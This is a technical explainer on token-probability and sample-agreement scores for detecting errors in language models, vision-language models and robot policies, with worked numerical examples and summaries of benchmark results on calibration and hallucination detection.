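# Token-level uncertainty and sample agreement as error signals in vision-language models and robot policies

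## What the models output and how an error detector is judged

Uncertainty-based error detection uses a generative model's own outputs to estimate which of them are probably wrong. Two simple versions come from research on language models, and neither needs a second model trained on labelled mistakes. Token uncertainty is a score computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single pass. Widely spread probabilities are treated as a sign of possible error. Sample agreement compares several outputs for the same input, on the assumption that a model should repeat an answer it has learned well.

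Researchers have since applied both signals to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, and to vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and an instruction and produce motor commands. All of these models share most of their machinery, but a robot's failure, such as dropping a cup, is a different kind of event from a false sentence. This difference affects what the scores can detect and how to evaluate them.

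### Tokens, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and this repeats until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

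Temperature, written τ, sets how strongly the draw favours the leading token. Softmax divides every score by τ first, so that the probability of token v is exp(s(v)/τ) divided by the sum of exp(s(u)/τ) over all tokens u. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At three temperatures those scores give:

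| Temperature | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.71 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 0.95 | 42% |

As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. As τ grows, the three probabilities drift towards a third each.

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is. At τ = 1 the three tokens contribute 0.246, 0.350 and 0.118, for a total of 0.71 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and ln 3, about 1.10, if all three were equally likely. Entropy is computed from the whole distribution and does not depend on which token was produced or whether that token is right, so a model that has learned a false date from its training text can reproduce it with an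 entropy near zero.

Reported agreement between samples also depends on the temperature chosen for sampling. Greedy decoding returns the same output every time, so the samples always agree and their agreement carries no information. At τ = 2, two samples match only 42% of the time, even though the underlying scores are the same.

Spread can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the task or the data. For example, even a driver with twenty years on the same route cannot say to the minute when the bus will reach the station. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model has not learned, just as a visitor may not know which bus goes to the hospital but can find out from a route map. The epistemic kind is usually the one of interest for catching errors, but the 0.71 nats above could be either. The entropy is the same whether a, b and c are three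 good ways to begin the same answer, which is harmless, or begin three rival answers because the model never learned the fact, which is a warning sign. Semantic entropy is one attempt to address this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

### Adding images and motor commands

Most recent VLMs have three parts, according to *OpenVLA* (2024). A visual encoder converts image patches into vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model processes them much like earlier text tokens. The model still outputs a probability distribution over the next text token, so the formulas for both checks apply unchanged.

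A VLA starts from a VLM and learns from recorded robot demonstrations. Some VLAs keep the VLM's token format and encode each motor command as tokens that represent small ranges of movement. Others add a module that generates the movement as continuous numbers, so the movement has no token probabilities. Both designs are still in use, judging by the overview of recent policies in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

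Most of the experiments on robot failure use OpenVLA, pi-0 or pi-0-FAST. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot episodes, that outputs each arm movement as seven tokens. Pi-0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a VLM with an added module that generates 50 future actions at a time as continuous values (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). Pi-0-FAST compresses such chunks of actions into short strings of tokens, which it predicts one after another (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025, *FAST*).

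Real robots are slow and expensive to test, so much of the evidence comes from simulators. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction. SimplerEnv simulates two real set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) found that policies that did better in SimplerEnv also tended to do better on the real robots.

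### What counts as an error

A grader can mark a language model's answer to a factual question as soon as it is complete by comparing it with a reference answer. If the model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, the answer is wrong, however well the sentence reads. For a question about an image, the grader has to check the answer against the image, because general knowledge isn't enough. "The mug is on the table" may be true of most kitchens but false of the one in the photograph. In both cases the grader gives the whole answer one mark.

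A robot policy is judged by the outcome of each rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. In LIBERO, a rollout succeeds when the scene meets a set of conditions, such as the drawer being open and the bowl being inside it. These conditions don't measure the quality of individual commands. In the real-robot tests of *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in VLAs, a task ran for 200 to 500 timesteps and received a single label at the end. At seven tokens per timestep, OpenVLA would emit 2,100 tokens in 300 timesteps, with only one label for all of them.

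Many of the commands in a failed rollout are good. A policy can also miss a grasp, try again and succeed, or move smoothly and confidently towards the wrong object. That last mistake is easy to make in one of the LIBERO suites, where two identical bowls differ only in position. Annotators marking failure times for *SAFE* could not find a clear point to mark in some recordings, because an arm that keeps missing the same grasp until time runs out has not failed at any particular attempt.

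A detector for rollouts has to turn a stream of scores into one decision. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) mostly uses the confidence before the first action, because an early warning is more useful than a late one. *SAFE* raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold, which is the same as judging a rollout by its highest score so far.

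Differences in rollout length can bias such a comparison. LIBERO stops a rollout when the robot succeeds and lets a failing one run to the limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* evaluates all LIBERO rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### What "training-free" covers

A score is training-free if it needs no detector trained on labelled errors, though it can still depend on labels in other ways.

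A score is label-free if it can be computed and used to rank outputs without any graded cases. Mean token entropy at a temperature fixed in advance qualifies. A score is label-tuned if it uses no trained detector but at least one of its settings was chosen using graded cases. The token scores in *SAFE* are label-tuned. *SAFE* tested two versions of each score, one using only the current timestep and one summing the values over the rollout so far, and kept the version that separated labelled rollouts better. It chose the distance setting for an agreement score, which groups similar actions into clusters, the same way.

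An alarm needs a threshold for stopping the robot as well as a ranking, and the usual methods set that threshold using outcomes. Even a conformal threshold, which is set from held-out successes to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, requires someone to confirm that those rollouts succeeded. A working alarm is therefore rarely label-free, whatever score it uses. Setting a threshold still relies on labels far less than training a detector, which means fitting all the weights of a small network to labelled successes and failures. Using labelled data to choose between two versions of a score gives it a small advantage by comparison, but a score chosen this way should not be described as label-free.

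### AUROC, balanced accuracy and calibration

Suppose a policy attempts eight rollouts, and a score gives a probability of failure for each. The numbers are invented.

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of failure | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Outcome | failed | failed | succeeded | failed | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |

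AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random failure has a higher score than a random success. Three failures and five successes make 15 failure-success pairs. The failures at 9% and 8% score higher than all five successes, and the failure at 6% scores higher than every success except the one at 7%. The failure has the higher score in 14 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that failures tend to get the lower scores. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores but doesn't help choose the threshold for an alarm.

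Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so it requires a threshold. With the threshold at 5%, the detector flags all three failures and one success in five, so balanced accuracy is the mean of 100% and 80%, or 0.90. The detector flags nothing and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5 if the threshold is 50%, which someone who took the percentages at face value might choose.

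Plain accuracy can overrate an alarm that never sounds, especially where failures are rare. In the tests for *SAFE*, pi-0 completed 85.2% of its rollouts on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks. Such an alarm would have had an accuracy of 85.2% there, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Both measures ignore timing, so an alarm that sounds after the cup has hit the floor still counts as a catch. *SAFE* therefore also reports how far into a failed rollout the alarm sounds on average.

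Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. By Zollo and Zemel's definition for robots, a calibrated policy succeeds on 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. The confidence reported for the eight rollouts above is poorly calibrated. The stated chances of failure average 5%, but three of the eight rollouts (37.5%) failed.

Expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. It is the average gap between the stated and observed failure rates across equal-sized bins of cases sorted by confidence. With two bins of four cases, the riskier half has a stated failure rate of 7.5% and an observed rate of 75%, while the safer half has 2.5% and 0%. The gaps are 67.5 and 2.5 points, so the calibration error is 35 points, even though the score correctly orders 14 of the 15 pairs of one failure and one success.

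The Brier score supports the same conclusion. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better. The score here is 0.32, while assigning every rollout the overall failure rate of 37.5% would have given 0.23.

Multiplying every stated chance by 7.5 raises the average to 37.5% and lowers the calibration error to about 19 points, but the AUROC stays at 0.93 because the order is the same. The forecaster who always says 37.5% is perfectly calibrated on these eight rollouts but can't rank them, so the AUROC is 0.5. Platt scaling, one of the repairs that Zollo and Zemel consider, is a more careful version of the multiplication. It fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to labelled outcomes, so the resulting score is label-tuned. The ranking stays the same as long as a single rising curve is applied to the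 whole score.

There is little reason to expect a VLA's raw token probabilities to be well calibrated, because training fits them to the next action in a demonstration and does not directly tie them to task success. Zollo and Zemel argue that the two can still be linked, since a policy in familiar surroundings should both give high probability to its actions and succeed more often, but they treat this as something to test. For an alarm whose threshold is set from past rollouts, what matters most is how well the score ranks rollouts by risk of failure, so AUROC is the first metric to check. Calibration becomes important when someone reads the score as a probability of success, for instance to decide whether a robot that reports 95% confidence should be allowed to handle fragile objects.

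## Scores from token probabilities

Scores built from token probabilities require very little extra computation, because the model already computes those probabilities when it generates text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* that scoring took about 4% of the running time in one set of coding tests and 2% in another. Token scores differ in which probabilities they use and how they turn the token values into one value for the answer. Either choice can change which of two answers looks more uncertain.

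### The formulas

Let p_t be the probability the model gave to the token it produced at step t, and let T be the number of tokens in the answer. P(v) is the probability of any token v in the vocabulary at a given step.

| Score | Formula | Probabilities used |
|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-probability | −(1/T) Σ ln p_t | Produced tokens |
| Maximum negative log-probability | largest value of −ln p_t | Least likely produced token |
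| Sequence probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T | Produced tokens |
| Perplexity | exp(mean negative log-probability) | Produced tokens |
| Token entropy at one step, H_t | −Σ P(v) ln P(v) | Whole distribution |
| Mean token entropy | (1/T) Σ H_t | Whole distribution at every step |
| Maximum token entropy | largest value of H_t | Whole distribution at the most spread-out step |
| Margin | P(top token) − P(second token) | Two leading tokens |
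| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ P(v)² | Whole distribution |

High values mean more doubt, except for sequence probability and the margin, where low values do.

The three-token vocabulary from the earlier temperature example, where a, b and c have probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, shows how these scores differ. The negative log-probability is 0.35 if the model produces a, 1.35 if it produces b and 3.35 if it produces c. The entropy is 0.71 nats whichever token the model produces, because it is the average of those three values weighted by each token's probability. The Gini impurity, which is the chance that two draws differ, is 0.43.

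A token with a probability of 0.5 has a negative log-probability of 0.69, however the remaining probability is distributed. If one other token has all of it, the entropy is also 0.69 and the margin between the top two tokens is zero. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy rises to 2.65 but the margin widens to 0.49. The step with fifty alternatives is therefore more uncertain by entropy, but the step with one alternative is more uncertain by margin. Neither measure is right in general, because a single alternative could be a different date or just a synonym.

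Papers use similar names for different scores. Wu and colleagues use "Max Probability" for one minus the probability of the most probable token, taking the highest value in a line of code. Some robot papers use "max prob." for the maximum negative log-probability. Under greedy decoding, the two scores rank answers the same way because the generated token is always the most probable one, but their averages over tokens can rank answers differently.

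### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every score in the table. For a commercial model, the scores users can compute depend on what its interface returns. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of error detectors for language models, treats models available only through an interface as returning only text, which would rule out all of these scores.

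Some of these scores can be computed from only part of the token distribution. Perplexity requires only the probability of each produced token, and the margin requires only the top two probabilities at each step. Entropy is harder to recover from a short list. Suppose an interface returns the five most likely tokens and their probabilities add up to 0.95. The missing 0.05 adds 0.15 nats to the entropy if it belongs to one token, but 0.73 nats if it is spread evenly over 100,000. It hardly affects Gini impurity, because it adds at most 0.0025 to the sum of squared probabilities.

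### Length, mean and maximum

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of about 0.43, the product of the three. The negative log-probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.05, so the mean is about 0.28, the maximum is 0.69 and the perplexity is 1.33.

We can compare it with two longer answers. One has ten tokens, each with probability 0.9. The other has twelve tokens, eleven at 0.98 and one, perhaps a year, at 0.2.

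| Answer | Sequence probability | Mean negative log-probability | Maximum negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 10 tokens | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 12 tokens | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.61 |

The three-token answer ranks as the safest by sequence probability but the most doubtful by mean token uncertainty. The twelve-token answer ranks first for checking by maximum token uncertainty, although its mean is only about half that of the three-token answer.

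Sequence probability can only fall as an answer grows. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a sequence probability of 0.37, lower than that of a three-token answer with one token at 0.5 and the other two near 1. Length normalisation divides the summed log-probabilities by the number of tokens, T. This removes the penalty on long answers but also reduces the effect of a single uncertain token when the rest are easy to predict.

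The maximum avoids dilution, but it also depends on length. If each token independently had a 1% chance of a very high value, a 10-token answer would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a 500-token answer about 99% of the time. A compromise is to average only the highest values, or to score a long output in pieces, as Wu and colleagues do with lines of code.

### Where the scores come from

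Li and colleagues credit length-normalised entropy to Malinin and Gales's *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2021). This score averages the length-normalised negative log-probability over several sampled answers to estimate how spread out the model's whole answers are. Averaged over 17 datasets, the score with five samples beat the perplexity of a single answer on only one of the four models that OpenHalDet tested in full.

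*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces another score, P(True), to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). To compute it, the user shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of the token "true". The robot papers took their token scores from Huang and colleagues' *Look Before You Leap* (2023), a study of uncertainty measures for language models.

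### What the scores confuse

Token entropy can be higher when a model is unsure how to word a correct answer than when it gives a wrong one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose the first tokens of those replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy at that step is 1.03 nats, though every reply is correct. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" the remaining 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20 nats, so checking the highest-entropy answers first would put the correct answer ahead of the wrong one.

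Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because one letter is the whole answer, while free text needs something like semantic entropy.

The formulas also treat every token as equally important. In "The bridge opened in about 1932", the year matters much more than "about", and most of the other words are easy to predict once the sentence has begun. Averaging over all the tokens therefore obscures uncertainty about the year. Taking the maximum avoids this, but if the model could just as easily have written "around" or "roughly" instead of "about", the highest value may come from that choice, which makes no difference to the meaning.

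Like entropy, the other formulas contain no information about the world, so they miss confident errors. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to catch "Sydney" at 0.95 would also flag every correct answer that is at least as uncertain.

Averaging uncertainty over tokens can also hide a mistake. Once a model has written a wrong intermediate result, it may carry out the rest of the calculation correctly and with high probability. Any uncertainty then appears only at the step where the solution went wrong, and a long, confident continuation lowers the average.

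### How well they find errors in text

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, averaged the 100 highest token entropies in each solution to a maths problem and used this average to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The AUROC was 0.718 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 0.817 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Both are clearly better than guessing, but on MATH500 the wrong solution still scored lower than the correct one in more than a quarter of random pairs.

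The setup limits how far those figures generalize. Shen and colleagues generated the solutions with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model with no post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model). At a temperature of 0.6, 27.6% of its attempts on MATH500 were correct. Calling every attempt a failure would therefore be right 72.4% of the time, while the entropy detector's reported accuracy was only 65.0%, so AUROC is a fairer measure here than accuracy.

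Length could account for part of the result. A longer solution has more tokens from which to draw the top 100, and a model that is failing to solve a problem may write more. A comparison with solution length alone would show how much entropy adds.

Shen and colleagues used entropy as the baseline in this experiment. They were testing the disagreement between the small model and a stronger one, Qwen3-8B, and this measure raised the AUROC to 0.773 and 0.851. The gain is useful, but the stronger model must run on every token, and someone who has access to it might prefer to use its answers instead.

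Their other experiments support looking at a few tokens instead of the average. They used a keyword list to sort words into planning terms, such as "assume" and "therefore", and execution terms, such as numbers and operators. Planning terms made up 1.9% of the classified tokens overall but 15.8% of those in the top 1% by entropy.

They then let the stronger model write only the tokens where the two models disagreed most, about 4% of the total. Average accuracy across six maths benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. Handing over a random 25% of tokens raised it to only 26.4%. The high-disagreement tokens overlapped strongly with the high-entropy ones, so entropy tends to rise where the choice of token matters.

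Wu and colleagues used tests to detect mistakes in computer code and uncertainty to help locate them. Their system writes a program line by line and tests it along the way. After a failure, it returns to the line named in the error message. If that line is unusable or keeps failing, it goes back to the most uncertain line and tries again.

The cleanest comparison changed only whether the uncertainty step was used. Adding it raised the share of tasks CodeLlama-7B solved on the HumanEval benchmark from 33% to 39%, or about ten more of the 164 tasks. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one benchmark. Without that step, returning to the lines named in error messages had already produced a larger gain, from 23% with ordinary decoding to 33%.

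Across seven models and six benchmarks, maximum token entropy and mean negative log-probability did best overall, but no score was best for every model and benchmark. On HumanEval, maximum entropy did best for DeepSeek-7B, with 52% of tasks solved. For CodeLlama-7B, the margin did best, with 44% solved compared with 39% for maximum entropy. The choice of score seems to matter less than the model and the task.

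OpenHalDet tests more directly whether a score separates correct factual answers from false ones, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. Its datasets include TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, which was written to draw out falsehoods that people often repeat. Self-evaluation in this table is OpenHalDet's version of P(True).

| Model | Perplexity, TriviaQA | Perplexity, TruthfulQA | Self-evaluation, TriviaQA | Self-evaluation, TruthfulQA |
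|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Average log-probability alone gives an impressive AUROC of 0.91, but on the same model this falls to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. We would expect such a drop if the model has learned some of those misconceptions well. Self-evaluation should be less affected by uncertainty about wording because it ends in a single token, but it does no better on TruthfulQA overall. It is a weak test when the model has already learned the misconception it is asked to check.

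SAPLMA, a small classifier trained on the models' internal activations, scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on TruthfulQA. It was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, so it may partly have learned which questions the models tend to get wrong. Even so, the activations contain useful information that is missing from the output probabilities.

Perplexity also scored lower on news summaries (0.54 to 0.64 across the four fully tested models) than on calls to software tools (0.66 to 0.83). A summary can be worded acceptably in many more ways than a tool call, so doubt about wording probably explains some of the gap. Li and colleagues used one random seed and tested on a fifth of each dataset, which leaves only about 33 problems for HumanEval, so small differences between scores deserve little weight.

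### What post-training changes

A base model, one trained only to predict text, should give sensible probabilities because poor calibration raises its training loss. Suppose it gives 70% to one of two options in cases where that option is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on these cases is 0.696 nats, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining makes such corrections wherever they are simple to learn, which leaves the base model roughly calibrated there.

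Post-training optimizes for other goals and can make token probabilities less calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%, but it also raised the expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, raised the error to 0.22. The total increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

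P(True) is also biased by who appears to have given the answer. On average, the six models' confidence in an answer was 15.8 percentage points higher when the prompt presented it as their own than when the same answer came from the user. Putting the answer in the user's message is an easy partial fix.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises confidence further. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. After Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, its average confidence on a 2024 maths competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

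The paper defines confidence as the plain sequence probability, but its reported values appear to be length-normalised somehow. For a 500-token solution, a sequence probability of 0.88 would require an average token probability of 0.9997.

Ma and colleagues also show that a reward for correctness alone does nothing to preserve the spread of probability across correct solutions, which leaves the model free to become very confident. They claim to prove further that this reward drives the model to put all its probability on a single correct solution. That claim is too strong, because splitting the probability evenly between two correct solutions earns the same reward as choosing one.

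The reward also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for calibration and reports better calibrated models. Ma and colleagues found that this method also improved calibration in their experiments, but noticeably reduced accuracy. They avoid the trade-off by training the model to state its confidence after the solution and rewarding that part separately. This stated confidence is a different signal from the token probabilities.

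Poorly calibrated scores can still rank answers well, as in the earlier example of eight rollouts. Two of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In one, instruction tuning and the chat template raised its calibration error on MMLU from 0.07 to 0.17. In the other, the instruction-tuned model's perplexity separated true from false trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.91. The tasks differ, so this evidence is only suggestive. After post-training, a token probability of 0.95 can't be treated as a 95% chance of being right, and an alarm threshold set before the training can't be reused.

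## Scores from agreement across sampled answers

Token scores describe a single answer, while sampling several answers shows what else the model might have generated. In an example from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), a model that has learned the capital of France answers Paris all three times, while one that hasn't may answer Naples, Rome and Berlin.

Sampling also helps when different lines of reasoning can reach the same answer. Two solutions to a maths problem can share almost no sentences and still both end in 42, and token scores for either solution don't measure that agreement. Most agreement scores need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial models whose interfaces don't return probabilities.

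### Majority and pairwise agreement

Majority agreement, often called self-consistency, suits answers short enough to compare directly. A program samples N responses at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answer from each, and reports the share that match the most common one. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, the agreement is 0.6 and the error score is 0.4.

The majority share doesn't reflect how the other answers divide. Ten answers split 5 and 5 have a majority share of 0.5, and so do ten answers split 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Comparing every pair of answers distinguishes the two cases, because 20 of the 45 pairs match in the first and only 10 in the second.

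Longer answers rarely match word for word, so a pairwise score needs to give partial credit. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of error detectors for small language models, splits each answer into claims and divides the number of claims two answers share by the number of distinct claims in both. Answers with claims A, B, C and A, B, D share two claims out of four, for an agreement of 0.5. The error score is one minus the average agreement over all pairs. Lexical similarity works in much the same way but compares wording instead of claims. It takes less compute but treats "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as only partly in agreement.

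### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores one answer, usually the one the user will read. It samples more answers to the same question and compares each sentence of the main answer with them. An invented detail should be absent from the other samples or conflict with them.

Li and colleagues test two versions. For each sentence in the main answer, the first finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from one. The second uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It averages each sentence's probability of contradiction over the samples and uses the highest average as the score for the whole answer.

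Suppose the main answer is "The bridge opened in 1932. It carries eight lanes of traffic." The NLI model compares each sentence with five samples. It gives the first sentence contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the second sentence 0.05 each time. The averages are 0.70 and 0.05. The answer's score is the higher average, 0.70, so the user knows to check the date. The mean over the two sentences would have been only 0.38.

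A simpler version, used by Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compares short sequences of words. The score rises when the main answer contains wording that is rare in the samples. This needs no second neural network, but the score can also rise when the main answer states the same facts as the samples in different words.

### Semantic entropy

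Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 *Nature* paper. The method targets confabulations, their term for arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports that the 2024 design uses ten samples per question.

After sampling the answers, the program groups them by meaning, using an NLI model to test whether each answer entails the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" entail each other as answers to the same question, so they go into the same group. "Canberra, a city founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" doesn't entail the longer answer because it doesn't include the date. The two therefore go into separate groups, even though both name the right city.

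The program takes the answers in order. It adds each one to an existing group if that answer and a member of the group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group with it.

The counting version then treats each group's share of the samples as its probability. With c_j answers in group j and N answers in total, the entropy is −Σ (c_j/N) ln(c_j/N). Suppose that of ten answers about the capital of Australia, six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The groups contribute 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, for a total of about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

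If all ten answers mean Sydney, or all ten mean Canberra, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 nats.

Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question. In the batch with 0.90 nats, "Canberra" and "Melbourne" get the same score, although six samples support "Canberra" and only one supports "Melbourne". SelfCheckGPT would score them differently because it evaluates a particular answer.

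The likelihood-weighted version also uses the model's probabilities. It adds up the sequence probabilities of the distinct wordings in each group, then divides by the total for all groups. Suppose the six Canberra answers use two wordings with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.15, the Sydney answers all use one wording with 0.25, and the Melbourne answer has 0.05. The sums are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05. Dividing them by their total, 0.85, gives 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.81 nats.

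Plain sequence probabilities give too little weight to groups of long answers, so a common fix is to normalise them by length. Ciosek and colleagues call this a heuristic and report results with and without it. Kossen and colleagues instead count the sampled answers in each group, which avoids the problem and needs no access to probabilities.

Descriptions of the weighted version also differ. Kossen and colleagues average −ln p over the groups, weighting every group equally. For the three probabilities above, this gives 1.50 nats instead of 0.81, because the rare Melbourne answer now gets a third of the weight. An alarm threshold from one implementation therefore can't be copied to another.

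### EigenScore

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) to measure disagreement among sampled answers without grouping the answers. Li and colleagues' implementation averages the hidden states over the tokens of each answer to get one vector per answer. It then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors, adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry, and averages the base-10 logarithms of the singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each direction.

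With five identical answers, the covariance is zero and all five singular values equal 0.001, so the score is −3. If the answers differ along one direction enough to raise one value to about 1, the score is −2.4, and with three such directions it is −1.2. The score is therefore highest when answers differ in several independent ways.

Measuring the distance between answers' hidden states avoids an all-or-nothing decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. But hidden states also reflect wording and length, so distance between two vectors isn't necessarily a difference in meaning. The method also requires an open-weight model.

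### Results in recent benchmarks

Ciosek and colleagues described semantic entropy as state of the art in 2025. It did much worse in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which drew five samples per question and reused them for every agreement score. These are the average AUROCs over 17 datasets, with single-answer perplexity for comparison:

| Model | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT (similarity) | SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | Lexical similarity | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
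|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Semantic entropy comes last on every model, and perplexity beats all five agreement scores on three of the four. The low AUROCs may be slightly inflated. Li and colleagues apply a rule for orienting scores whose direction varies, and none of their published AUROCs is below 0.5, so a score that ranks errors the wrong way round would look weakly predictive.

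Sampling isn't useless here, though. On TriviaQA, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.83 to 0.92 and beat perplexity on all four models.

The implementation probably explains part of semantic entropy's low scores. On maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while lexical similarity scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on the same samples, so the samples contained a useful signal that the grouping lost. Two worked solutions rarely entail each other sentence for sentence, even when they reach the same number, so nearly every solution may have ended up in its own group. Comparing only the final numbers would be a better test.

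The weighting also looks doubtful. As described, the benchmark weights each sampled answer by its likelihood and adds up the weights in each group. This counts probability twice, because a likely answer appears more often and also gets a larger weight each time. If three answers have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and appear 6, 3 and 1 times, this method gives an entropy of 0.59 nats instead of 0.90.

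The sampling settings also hide some of the model's uncertainty from agreement scores. Li and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.95 at the step that decides the answer, every sample will contain "Sydney" there. Perplexity would still differ between a probability of 0.95 and one of 0.999.

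Cherif reports an even worse result for semantic entropy, an AUROC of 0.473 over 600 answers, which is slightly worse than guessing. Cherif reversed the score and reports 0.527. Pairwise agreement did better, at 0.638. The study tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three datasets and drew five samples per question.

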